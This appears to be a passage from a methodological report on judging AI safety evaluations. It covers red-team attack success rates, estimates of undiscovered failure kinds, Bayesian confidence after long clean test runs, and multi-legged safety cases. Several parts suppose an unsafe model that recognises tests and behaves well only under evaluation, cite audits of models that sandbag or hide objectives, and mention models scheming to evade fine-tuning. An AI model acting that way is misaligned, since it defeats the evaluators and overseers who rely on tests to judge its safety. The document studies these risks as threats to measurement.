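Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognising all the campaigns as tests and behaving well throughout. Otherwise, it passes each campaign with probability 0.1, while a safe model passes each with probability 0.9. Five clean campaigns then provide about 2.6 bits of evidence for safety instead of 15.85, because the unsafe model has at least a 10% chance of passing any number of them.

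It is hard to test human auditors often enough to measure their success rate precisely. In one exercise that *AuditBench* cites, three of four teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform. The test used ten models and one team of auditors, who could not repeat it blind once they knew the answers. The researchers concluded that they could not estimate a detection rate, and valued the exercise for showing how audit methods fail.

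### Comparing attack success rates

Red-team reports often give an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for using such rates to show that one model is safer than another or that one attack method is stronger. The two rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure its quantity (measurement validity).

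One published comparison fails the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. But the evaluators picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the first method and took a single response for the second. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

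Much of a high attack success rate can come from repetition alone. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to an older model 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier study had reached 88% against the same model, though a different judge scored those results. A laboratory comparing its new model with its old one should therefore give red-teamers the same number of tries against each.

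The requests themselves can make a rate invalid. In the earlier study, 31% to 52% of the 160 requests succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. Many were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the policy clearly allowed.

A judge can also make two equally safe models appear to differ. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against both, and the judge labels 80% of each model's outputs correctly. For one model, it catches 76% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

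In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, changing the judge reversed which of two models looked more vulnerable to an attack. With a rule-based judge, the attack's measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities are comparable, check that complying with each request would be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. Evaluators should also keep every response and verdict, because they often can't correct mistakes in these steps later without detailed logs.

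### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

Red-teamers who are looking for new kinds of failure need to know how much they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate uses the finds that have occurred exactly once, called singletons:

probability that the next find is of a new kind ≈ number of singletons / total number of finds.

*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

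The laboratory's 50 runs against the early version produced 40 failures, one per successful run. Suppose a reviewer sorts them into 12 kinds, with counts of 10, 7, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Four of the 40 failures are the only one of their kind, so the next failure has about a 4/40, or 10%, chance of being a new kind. A common mistake is to divide by the 12 kinds instead, which gives 33%. The chance that the next run finds a new kind is 4/50, or 8%, because 10 of the 50 runs found no failure.

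We can see why the method works by setting one of the 40 failures aside. Its kind would be new to someone who had seen only the other 39 exactly when that kind occurs once among the 40, which is true of four of the failures.

The estimate is rough because it rests on so few finds. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true probability could be over 20%. The result also depends on how finely the reviewer sorts the failures, since narrower categories produce more singletons. The estimate doesn't measure severity, and a kind of failure that nobody has seen could be the worst one.

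Good–Turing assumes that finds are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Separate runs of an unchanged program come close to this, but a single adaptive campaign doesn't. If a tester finds a weakness and exploits it ten times, there are no singletons, so the estimate is zero even if many other weaknesses remain. Paying a tester only for new kinds of failure makes every find a singleton, which puts the estimate at 100% even if hardly any weaknesses are left.

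### What software testers have learned

Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a program tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Here a "species" can be a path that an input takes through the software's code. An input that reveals a new bug also counts as a new species, so the probability that the next input finds a new species is an upper bound on the probability that it reveals a new bug.

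In Böhme's example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives a discovery probability of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the probability was below 1 in a million.

Böhme also estimated the total number of paths with a formula called Chao1, which adds roughly (kinds seen once)²/(2 × kinds seen twice) to the number already found. By that estimate, the fuzzer had covered about 98% of the paths after one day, and six more days added only two percentage points. For the laboratory's 12 kinds of failure, with four seen once and two seen twice, the formula gives an estimate of about 16 kinds in all.

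These figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer could generate. Likewise, the laboratory's 16 kinds of failure would not include any that its red-teaming program cannot find.

The time since the last discovery is a much worse guide to when to stop. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, it had last found one 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become about nine times rarer. Red-teamers who stop because they have found nothing new for a few days may be relying on the same poor guide.

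Many fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, as red-teamers do. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) found that estimators designed for non-learning fuzzers substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the fuzzer does learn, because its probability of finding a particular error rises as it learns. An engineer who trusts such an estimate might stop orders of magnitude too early.

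Dependence between finds can also have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which the 100th run reaches an unexplored region of the code. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate becomes 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3 out of 100. In tests on real software, a tester using the ordinary estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping as one using the corrected estimate. Red-teamers can use the same correction when one transcript contains several related failures.

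New finds also require increasing amounts of computing power. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of computer time spent on almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines could find the known bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within the same period required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it. They calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the times in their data and assumed that the machines could work together without overhead, so the number needed in practice would be higher.

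If red-teaming follows the same pattern, a developer can check with few tests whether a new model still has the old failures, but the same number of tests may find few new ones. A record made up mostly of repeated failures is therefore weak evidence that the model has no others.

### Use on language models

Little published work applies these estimates to the failures red-teamers find in language models. Researchers have mostly used them for other things. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use singletons in the training data to predict false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses Good–Turing to estimate how many of the different meanings a model might express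 are missing from a sample of its answers. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses similar methods to estimate how many theorems models know.

Research on failures has mostly counted what testers found. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automatically searches for a model's errors and groups them into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation 0.86). *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of kinds of failure grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures observed, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this by counting the kinds in samples of different sizes from one application. The laboratory could run a small version of that test by drawing random subsets of 10, 20 and 30 from its 40 failures and plotting the number of kinds in each.

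It could also compare two red teams that work separately. Suppose one finds eight kinds of failure, the other finds nine, and six are the same. The second team found six of the first team's eight kinds, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all kinds, the total is 9/0.75, or 12, and the two teams together have found 11. This method is called capture-recapture. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study that used it to estimate how complete a language-model security audit was.

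The calculation requires the teams' finds to be independent. If both teams look first for well-known weaknesses, their finds will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. Theodoro used capture-recapture to count AI agents' actions that were missing from incomplete logs. In a simulation where the logs lost records at random, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that another record couldn't show, the intervals contained it only 19% of the time and were barely wider.

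## Form a degree of belief after a long run without failures

A decision-maker who sees a test run without failures wants to know how probable it is that the model meets the claim. An upper bound doesn't give that probability, because it also depends on what the decision-maker believed about the model and the tests beforehand. With some reasonable starting beliefs, a longer run without failures justifies less confidence than a shorter one.

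### Why the starting belief matters

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe before the test (the prior) by the likelihood ratio of the result to give the odds after it (the posterior). If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe model fails half as often, the laboratory's 3,000 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.22, assuming they are independent. Three reviewers who put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10%, 50% and 90% would then lower it to 2%, 18% and 67%. The posterior depends more on the prior when the harm is rarer. If an unsafe model fails on only 1 in 10,000 prompts, and a safe one still fails half as often, the ratio is 0.86 and the reviewers end at 9%, 46% and 89%.

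The harm rate could take any value from 0 to 1, so a complete prior has to assign a probability to every range of rates. A common default is the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally probable. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, it gives the laboratory's claim a probability of 95%, which matches the confidence level of the upper bound. But it also implies that, before the test, the model had a 50% chance of failing on more than half of all requests, which hardly anyone believes about a model that has had safety training.

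### Using only the beliefs one can defend

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) proposed a method for assessors who can't defend a complete prior. They had seen this problem when British experts assessed the safety software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and regulators eventually accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in the 1 in 10,000 claim justified treating the 1 in 1,000 claim as certain.

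The method is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the least favourable posterior these priors produce.

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 2,000 uses, and states nothing else about the failure rate. The least favourable prior puts the 99% at exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 1% at certain failure. The probability that the next use fails is then about 1.05%. Fifty clean tests rule out certain failure and lower the worst-case probability to 0.057%, or about 1 in 1,750. Further clean tests bring it closer to 1 in 2,000 but never below that, because the assessor has not said how far below 1 in 2,000 the rate might be.

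Without any tests, the method requires the assessor to be 99.91% confident in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 before treating a rate of 1 in 1,000 as certain.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many more tests the cautious method needs. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests justify a 99% probability that the next 46 uses will succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates. With the least favourable prior that fits those probabilities, the same conclusion required 46,861 clean tests.

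The least favourable prior also depends on the question. A prior that gives the worst answer about the next use may give too optimistic an answer about an upper bound. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that reusing a worst-case prior from another question leads to unjustified optimism.

### Adding doubt about independence

All these calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt that assumption. They use a model with two states, success and failure, and two unknown numbers. One is x, the overall probability that a test fails. The other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. To keep the overall rate at x, a failure must follow a success with probability (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The probability that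 all n tests succeed is therefore:

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ = x, the tests are independent and this becomes (1 − x)^n. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. At λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of a clean run is 1 − x however long the run is. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests.

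The assessor states three things before testing:

- They have confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some low target ε.
- They want to claim that the rate is below b, which is higher than ε.
- They give probability φ to positive correlation between the tests.

The least favourable prior puts θ at exactly ε, with independent tests. It puts the rest at a rate barely above b, with φ of it at λ = 1. After n clean tests, the lowest confidence in the claim that fits these beliefs is:

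θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)].

This formula assumes that φ is at most 1 − θ. It leaves out negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, because Salako and Zhao found that doubts about it made no noticeable difference after a run without failures.

In the main example, the assessor is 75% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim 1 in 10,000. The table applies the formula to that example for three values of φ.

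| Clean tests | Confidence if φ = 0 | φ = 1% | φ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 81.4% |
| 26,000 | 96.9% | 95.4% | 83.9% |
| 54,000 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 81.3% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% | 73.4% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 78.9% | 27.2% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 33.6% | 4.8% |

With a 10% doubt, confidence peaks after about 26,000 tests without a failure. By 100,000 tests, it is lower than before testing began. A smaller doubt makes the peak later and higher, but confidence still eventually falls.

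The laboratory's claim of 1 in 1,000 is ten times weaker, so confidence in it starts to fall after a tenth as many clean prompts. Suppose the laboratory is 75% confident that the harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and has a 10% doubt about its tests. Its confidence in the 1 in 1,000 claim peaks after about 2,600 clean prompts. Running another 3,000 clean prompts after the first 3,000 would lower that confidence from 83.8% to 80.4%, even if prompts from the same template were unrelated (ρ = 0).

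### Why a very long clean run is suspicious

Even a good system, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests. A worse system whose tests all have the same outcome is almost certain to pass them, so a run without failures is strong evidence for the worse system over the good one.

Salako and Zhao note that an unreliable system could produce such a run if the tests happen to be easy, the program that generates them never produces the inputs that cause failures, or the scorer misses failures. These possibilities are closer to the laboratory's problem than the two-state model is. A language model usually starts each test prompt in a new conversation, so failing on one prompt doesn't make it more likely to fail on the next. But a faulty grader or a narrow set of templates affects every result, and setting λ = 1 is a simple way to represent that.

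The fall also occurs with ordinary fixed priors, not just worst-case ones, as *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows. In its example, a clay pot is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test is positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% for Italian clay, but 1% of pots are contaminated, and those test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five consecutive positive results, then falls toward 50% as contamination becomes the more likely explanation.

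The same calculation applies to laboratory tests. Suppose the model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, which counts as safe, or 1 in 1,000, which doesn't, and there is a 5% chance that the test cannot detect any failure. The probability that the model is safe rises from 50% to 92% after about 5,200 prompts without a failure, then falls to 66% after 30,000 and eventually approaches 50%.

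Confidence stops at 50% because the test is equally likely to be broken whether or not the model is safe, so a broken test provides no information. In Salako and Zhao's worst case, all the doubt applies to systems that miss the claimed rate, so confidence falls to zero. Gunn and colleagues show that the limit depends heavily on this assumption. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80%. If the faulty test could still distinguish the two kinds of clay a little, confidence would dip and then rise toward certainty. Likewise, a long test would still have some value if the grader missed most harmful outputs, but not all.

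### The cap when the system may have no faults

Confidence doesn't fall if the system might have no faults at all, because a perfect system passes every test. Setting ε to zero in the formula leaves θ unchanged as the run grows, while the term for independent tests of a bad system shrinks to nothing. Confidence rises toward a limit:

θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ].

Salako and Zhao apply this to a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. If the assessor also gives a 10% probability to positive correlation, no number of clean tests can raise that confidence above 0.7/(0.7 + 0.09999), or about 87.5%. A long clean run rules out everything except a perfect system and a faulty one whose tests all succeed together, and both would keep passing tests.

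If the laboratory held the same beliefs about its model, it would reach 86.4% confidence after 3,000 independent prompts and 87.5% after 6,000. Further prompts would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. The laboratory would have to reduce φ from 10% to about 3.7% to make 95% confidence possible.

### Whether a language model could be fault-free

The assumption that a system may be perfect suits simple systems. Bishop and colleagues have in mind software with few functions, a simple design and some formal verification. Salako and Zhao reject the assumption for driverless cars because the cars rely on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task.

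Evidence from language models also counts against it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any special attack. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

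False alarms by the AI judge could explain part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But the actual judge flagged so few of Olmo's answers that false alarms probably cannot explain most of Llama's 74%, unless they were much more common for Llama. These are small models, and stronger ones may fail less often.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, likewise found that many requests have a small chance of producing the behaviour they tested for. Small samples easily miss such behaviour. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three answers, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% for that pair.

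The laboratory can avoid the fall without a perfect model, but the harm rate must be so low that even a very long test would probably find no failures. If the laboratory could defend 70% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10 million, its confidence would stay close to the cap for tests of up to 100,000 prompts. But it would need other grounds for that belief, since a test of that size cannot establish such a low rate.

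### How much depends on the worst case

Salako and Muhammad stress that worst-case priors do not represent what the assessor believes. A confidence of 4.8% in the table means that the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to guarantee more than 4.8%, not that the system is probably bad. To solve this, the assessor needs either more evidence about the tests or a better-supported belief about very low failure rates, since hiding the later clean results would not help.

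The second of these can make a large difference. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao let the assessor specify a complete prior for the failure rate and take the worst case only over correlation. They compare three priors, all with an average rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 5% doubt about positive correlation. After a million clean tests, their formula gives about 91%, 17% and 1% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The prior that produces the 91% figure puts much more probability on rates close to zero than the other two. Confidence eventually falls to zero under all three, but under that prior it falls so slowly that the decline might never matter in practice.

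Assuming independence is fairly harmless when the run is short or the doubt is very small. In the table, a 1% doubt lowers confidence by less than two percentage points over the first 26,000 tests. The assumption also makes more sense if the system resets between uses. It becomes dangerous when an assessor wants high confidence after a long run. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean tests support a failure rate below 4.7 in 100,000 at 99% confidence if the assessor is certain the tests are independent. If the assessor gives 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the same tests support only a rate below 1 in 10.

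A few failures can help, because they show that the tests do not all succeed together. In Salako and Zhao's driverless-car example, confidence eventually approached certainty after some failures, although it took many more successful miles. Such a recovery requires strong enough prior beliefs. Salako and Muhammad show that if the assessor has stated probabilities for only two ranges of failure rates, a single failure can permanently reduce the guaranteed probability of future success to zero.

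### Evidence about the tests

To raise the cap, the laboratory has to show that its test would have detected a problem. It already has some evidence: the same prompts and grader found 60 failures in the early version of its model. How much this helps depends on how likely a test that is blind to the final model's failures would have been to catch the early version anyway. Call that probability m. If a sound test would certainly have caught the early version, the cap becomes approximately:

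θ / (θ + mφ).

With θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.1, the cap rises from 87.5% to 93% if m is 0.5, and to 99% if m is 0.1. Because the early version fails openly, m may be high. A control with subtler failures would lower m.

Each check also addresses only some of the reasons for doubt. Suppose the 10% consists of 4% for a faulty grader, 4% for templates that are too easy and 2% for evaluation awareness. If people grade a sample of confirmed harmful outputs and rule out a faulty grader, the cap rises to 92%. If tests with new templates written by outsiders then rule out the concern about easy templates, it rises to 97%. Neither check reduces the 2% for evaluation awareness.

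Salako and Zhao advise assessors to gather enough evidence before starting a long test. For the laboratory, that means checking the grader and templates before paying for another 3,000 prompts.

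## Combine evaluation results with other evidence in a safety case

When most of the remaining doubt is about the test itself, a laboratory usually gains more from a different kind of evidence than from more prompts. Safety engineers use the term "multi-legged argument" for a case that supports one claim with two or more separate arguments. The second argument helps less if a single mistake could invalidate both.

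### When a second kind of evidence is worth more than further items

A claim that rests on testing can be false for two reasons: the test was too short, or one of its assumptions was wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, combine the two. If α is the doubt that remains when the assumptions hold, and d is the probability that they don't, then:

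total doubt ≤ α(1 − d) + d.

The formula assumes the worst case, that the claim is false whenever an assumption is false. In one example, a protection system handles 4,603 demands without a failure, which gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the assessor also has 1% doubt about the assumptions, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%.

Further clean tests reduce only α, so once d is larger than α(1 − d), no number of them can halve the total doubt. The laboratory is already past this point. If its 3,000 clean prompts are independent and it started from a uniform prior, α is 5%. If d, the doubt about the grader, the templates and evaluation awareness, is 10%, the total is 14.5%. Another 3,000 clean prompts would reduce the total to 10.2%, and no number of them could bring it below 10%.

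Suppose the laboratory also runs a small trial release in which people review the model's answers, and this evidence alone would leave a 20% doubt about the claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two arguments independent if their doubts multiply, so that two arguments that each give 90% confidence give 99% together. If the test and the trial were independent in this sense, the laboratory's total doubt would fall to 2.9%. But the grader and the human reviewers both use the laboratory's written definition of harm. If there is a 4% chance that the definition is wrong in a way that invalidates both arguments, the total doubt is 5.8%. That is still much lower than the 10.2% that would remain after testing another 3,000 prompts, even though the trial is weaker evidence than the test.

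Engineers have built two-legged arguments in several ways. Some combine a mathematical proof with testing, and others combine evidence about how a team built the system with an evaluation of the finished product. A third kind backs up a complicated main argument with a deliberately simple one. Sometimes two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other, which protects against mistakes in reasoning but not in the evidence.

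Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that real arguments are often independent. They cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists overstated the accuracy of these measurements, even though many separate groups checked one another's work.

### Testing combined with verification

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much a second argument adds to confidence in the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The first argument is a test without failures, in which a scorer decides whether each response is correct. The second is verification, a mathematical check that the software meets its specification.

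The test can mislead if the scorer is wrong, as can the verification if the specification is wrong. Someone who doubts the specification also has reason to doubt a scorer that relies on the same understanding of the system. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst case, in which a wrong scorer never reports a failure and any system passes verification against a wrong specification.

In one example they consider reasonably plausible, each argument alone leaves about 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. The table adds two more cases calculated with their formula.

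| Evidence | Doubt about the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| 4,602 clean tests | 12.4% |
| 9,204 clean tests | 12.7% |
| Successful verification | 12.0% |
| Successful verification and 4,602 clean tests | 4.5% |

After 4,602 clean tests, nearly all the remaining doubt about the model's safety comes from the possibility that the scorer is wrong. Doubling the number of tests slightly increases that doubt, because a longer clean run raises the probability that the scorer is wrong. Verification helps because it does not use the scorer.

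The example is also favourable because the assessor believes that the scorer is more likely to be right if the specification is wrong (71%) than if the specification is right (38%). The two mistakes therefore tend not to occur together. Littlewood and Wright give their covariance as 0.075, but the probabilities they list make it −0.075. If the two mistakes were unrelated and everything else stayed the same, the combined doubt would be 6.9%. With a covariance of +0.075, it would be 9.1%.

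When the scorer and the specification come from the same people, it is more realistic to assume that mistakes in the two are positively correlated. In another of their examples, each has an 80% chance of being right, and the chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% if the mistakes were unrelated. Adding verification to the clean tests then lowers the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

The laboratory can't verify its model mathematically, but it can look for the same kind of link. Its definition of harm is equivalent to the specification. If it uses that definition both to write the grader's instructions and to train a filter that blocks harmful answers, a harm missing from the definition will get past both.

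### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that adding a second argument can reduce confidence in a claim, even when that argument supports the claim on its own. In their main example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, the assessor is only 96.7% confident, which is less than with the tests alone.

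The reason becomes clear from what the assessor believes after the clean tests:

- There is a 98.7% probability that the specification is right and the system has faults, though almost certainly too few to break the claim.
- There is a 1.2% probability that the specification is right and the system is perfect.
- There is a 0.04% probability that the specification is wrong.

The system then passes verification. A system with any faults would pass against a correct specification only about five times in a million, so the pass nearly rules out the first possibility, on which nearly all the confidence rested. A perfect system would pass 88% of the time, and any system would pass against a wrong specification. Of the remaining probability, about 96% is on a perfect system and 4% on a wrong specification.

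The assessor believes that if the specification is wrong, the scorer almost certainly is too. In that case, the 10,006 clean tests provide no assurance, and the system probably fails more often than the claim allows. Littlewood and Wright point out that the clean tests had also raised the doubt about the specification from 0.034% to 0.042%, because they made a faulty scorer slightly more likely.

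In another example, 19,921 clean tests alone raise confidence from 59% to 71%, and a successful verification alone gives 67%. Adding the same tests to the successful verification raises confidence by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Littlewood and Wright say their results largely leave open whether real experts' beliefs would produce such cases, and they concede that some of the numbers look unrealistic. Before seeing any evidence, the assessor in the main example is almost certain that the specification is correct. The assumption that every system passes against a wrong specification may also exaggerate the effect. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding supportive tests to a supportive verification lowered confidence, and they suspect that their model doesn't allow one.

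Before evaluators collect a second kind of evidence, they should ask how likely a good result would be if the method were broken, and how likely it would be if the model were merely good enough. A result that is better than expected may point to a fault in the method, as may a very long run of tests without a failure.

### The risk that the whole argument is wrong

A decision-maker has to consider what happens if the safety argument fails. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), propose a simple bound on the probability that a system causes an accident the next time someone uses it:

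risk ≤ pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH.

Here qL is the low failure rate claimed in the argument, pL is the probability that the claim is true, and qH is the highest failure rate that seems credible if the claim is false. With qL at 1 in a billion, pL at 99% and qH at 1 in 1,000, the first term is about 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in 100,000. The total is about 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

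Improving the claim to 1 in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged. Raising pL from 99% to 99.9%, or lowering qH from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, would cut the total by a factor of ten. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong a carefully prepared safety assessment can be.

The laboratory's numbers are less extreme. Suppose it accepts its claim of 1 in 1,000 if the test was sound. It also thinks there is a 10% probability that the test was unsound, in which case the model would fail on at most 5% of requests. The table shows how several improvements would change the bound.

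| Change | Bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59% |
| Ten times as many independent clean prompts, for a claim of 1 in 10,000 | 0.51% |
| Checks on the grader and templates that halve the doubt about the test | 0.35% |
| A filter that blocks half of all harmful answers | 0.30% |

The filter is useful because it works whether or not the test was sound. But to rely on this, the laboratory has to show that the filter catches the kinds of harm the test might have missed.

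Fallback claims can also lower the second term. In the original example, suppose there is a 90% probability that a second layer of defence keeps the rate below 1 in 100,000 if the claim of 1 in a billion is false. The bound then falls from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 900,000. Bishop and colleagues recommend such chains of claims.

Accident-free use also lowers the bound, but slowly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate the effect with conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method from the previous section. If an assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and cannot rule out any failure rate if that is wrong, it takes about 1,000 accident-free uses for the bound to fall to 1 in 10,000. The three researchers advise deploying new systems in small numbers at first and watching for near misses as well as accidents. They also want companies and regulators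 to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, because otherwise pL and qH are largely guesses.

### Numbers for a cyber misuse case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case for the claim that an AI model cannot give attackers significant help with hacking. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in which reviewers estimate the probability of each basic claim, then combine these estimates into a probability for the main claim.

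Barrett and colleagues examined the part of a safety case which claims that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on three subclaims, including that monitoring detects all new attacks within a day. To illustrate their method, they gave the subclaims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these gives 43% confidence in the claim, if the subclaims are independent and nothing else in the argument is in doubt. The doubts about the subclaims (40%, 10% and 20%) add up to 70%, which leaves at least 30% confidence however the subclaims are related.

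The argument has seven components, counting the steps that connect the claims, and a full safety case has many more. Reaching 95% confidence in this argument's conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, whichever way the doubts are combined. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about future events, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

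These requirements are so strict because the argument fails if any component fails. Two independent arguments for the same conclusion would each need only about 78% confidence to give 95% together. If each had seven components, every component would need about 96.4% instead of 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that multiple diverse arguments might help, but did not test this.

To get the probabilities, they tried an automated version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough together. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting website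 Metaculus, meaning that they matched the actual frequencies more closely.

The panel then estimated how likely each of eight objections to the safety case was to hold. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. These included the objections that evaluators may bias tasks under pressure and that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. They expected further work on the safety case to deal with most of the objections.

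Barrett and colleagues present the small variation as an advantage because it makes the estimates reproducible. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and many of the same errors, so their agreement is little evidence that the estimates are right. Another 50 copies would add very little evidence, as with repeated ratings by one AI judge. The forecasting questions are also only a rough check on claims about AI safety, and we may never learn whether those claims are true.

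Some researchers object to such numbers more generally. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA, reviewed the proposed methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They knew of little evidence that any of the methods gives trustworthy results in practice. Supporters had mostly offered an example where their method gave a plausible answer, and Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples where the same methods gave implausible answers. They wanted further validation before anyone used the numbers to approve a critical system.

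Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single number can capture confidence in a safety case. In their method, reviewers check that the argument is logically sound and search for objections before assigning probabilities. Barrett and colleagues note that the method sets no threshold for sufficient evidence, and that Bloomfield and Rushby worry about how much human assessors' estimates vary.

A developer can't test for an attack that nobody has invented, so the safety case may rely on monitoring after release to catch new kinds of harm. But the monitoring may also miss such an attack, and the developer has no good basis for estimating the damage if it does.

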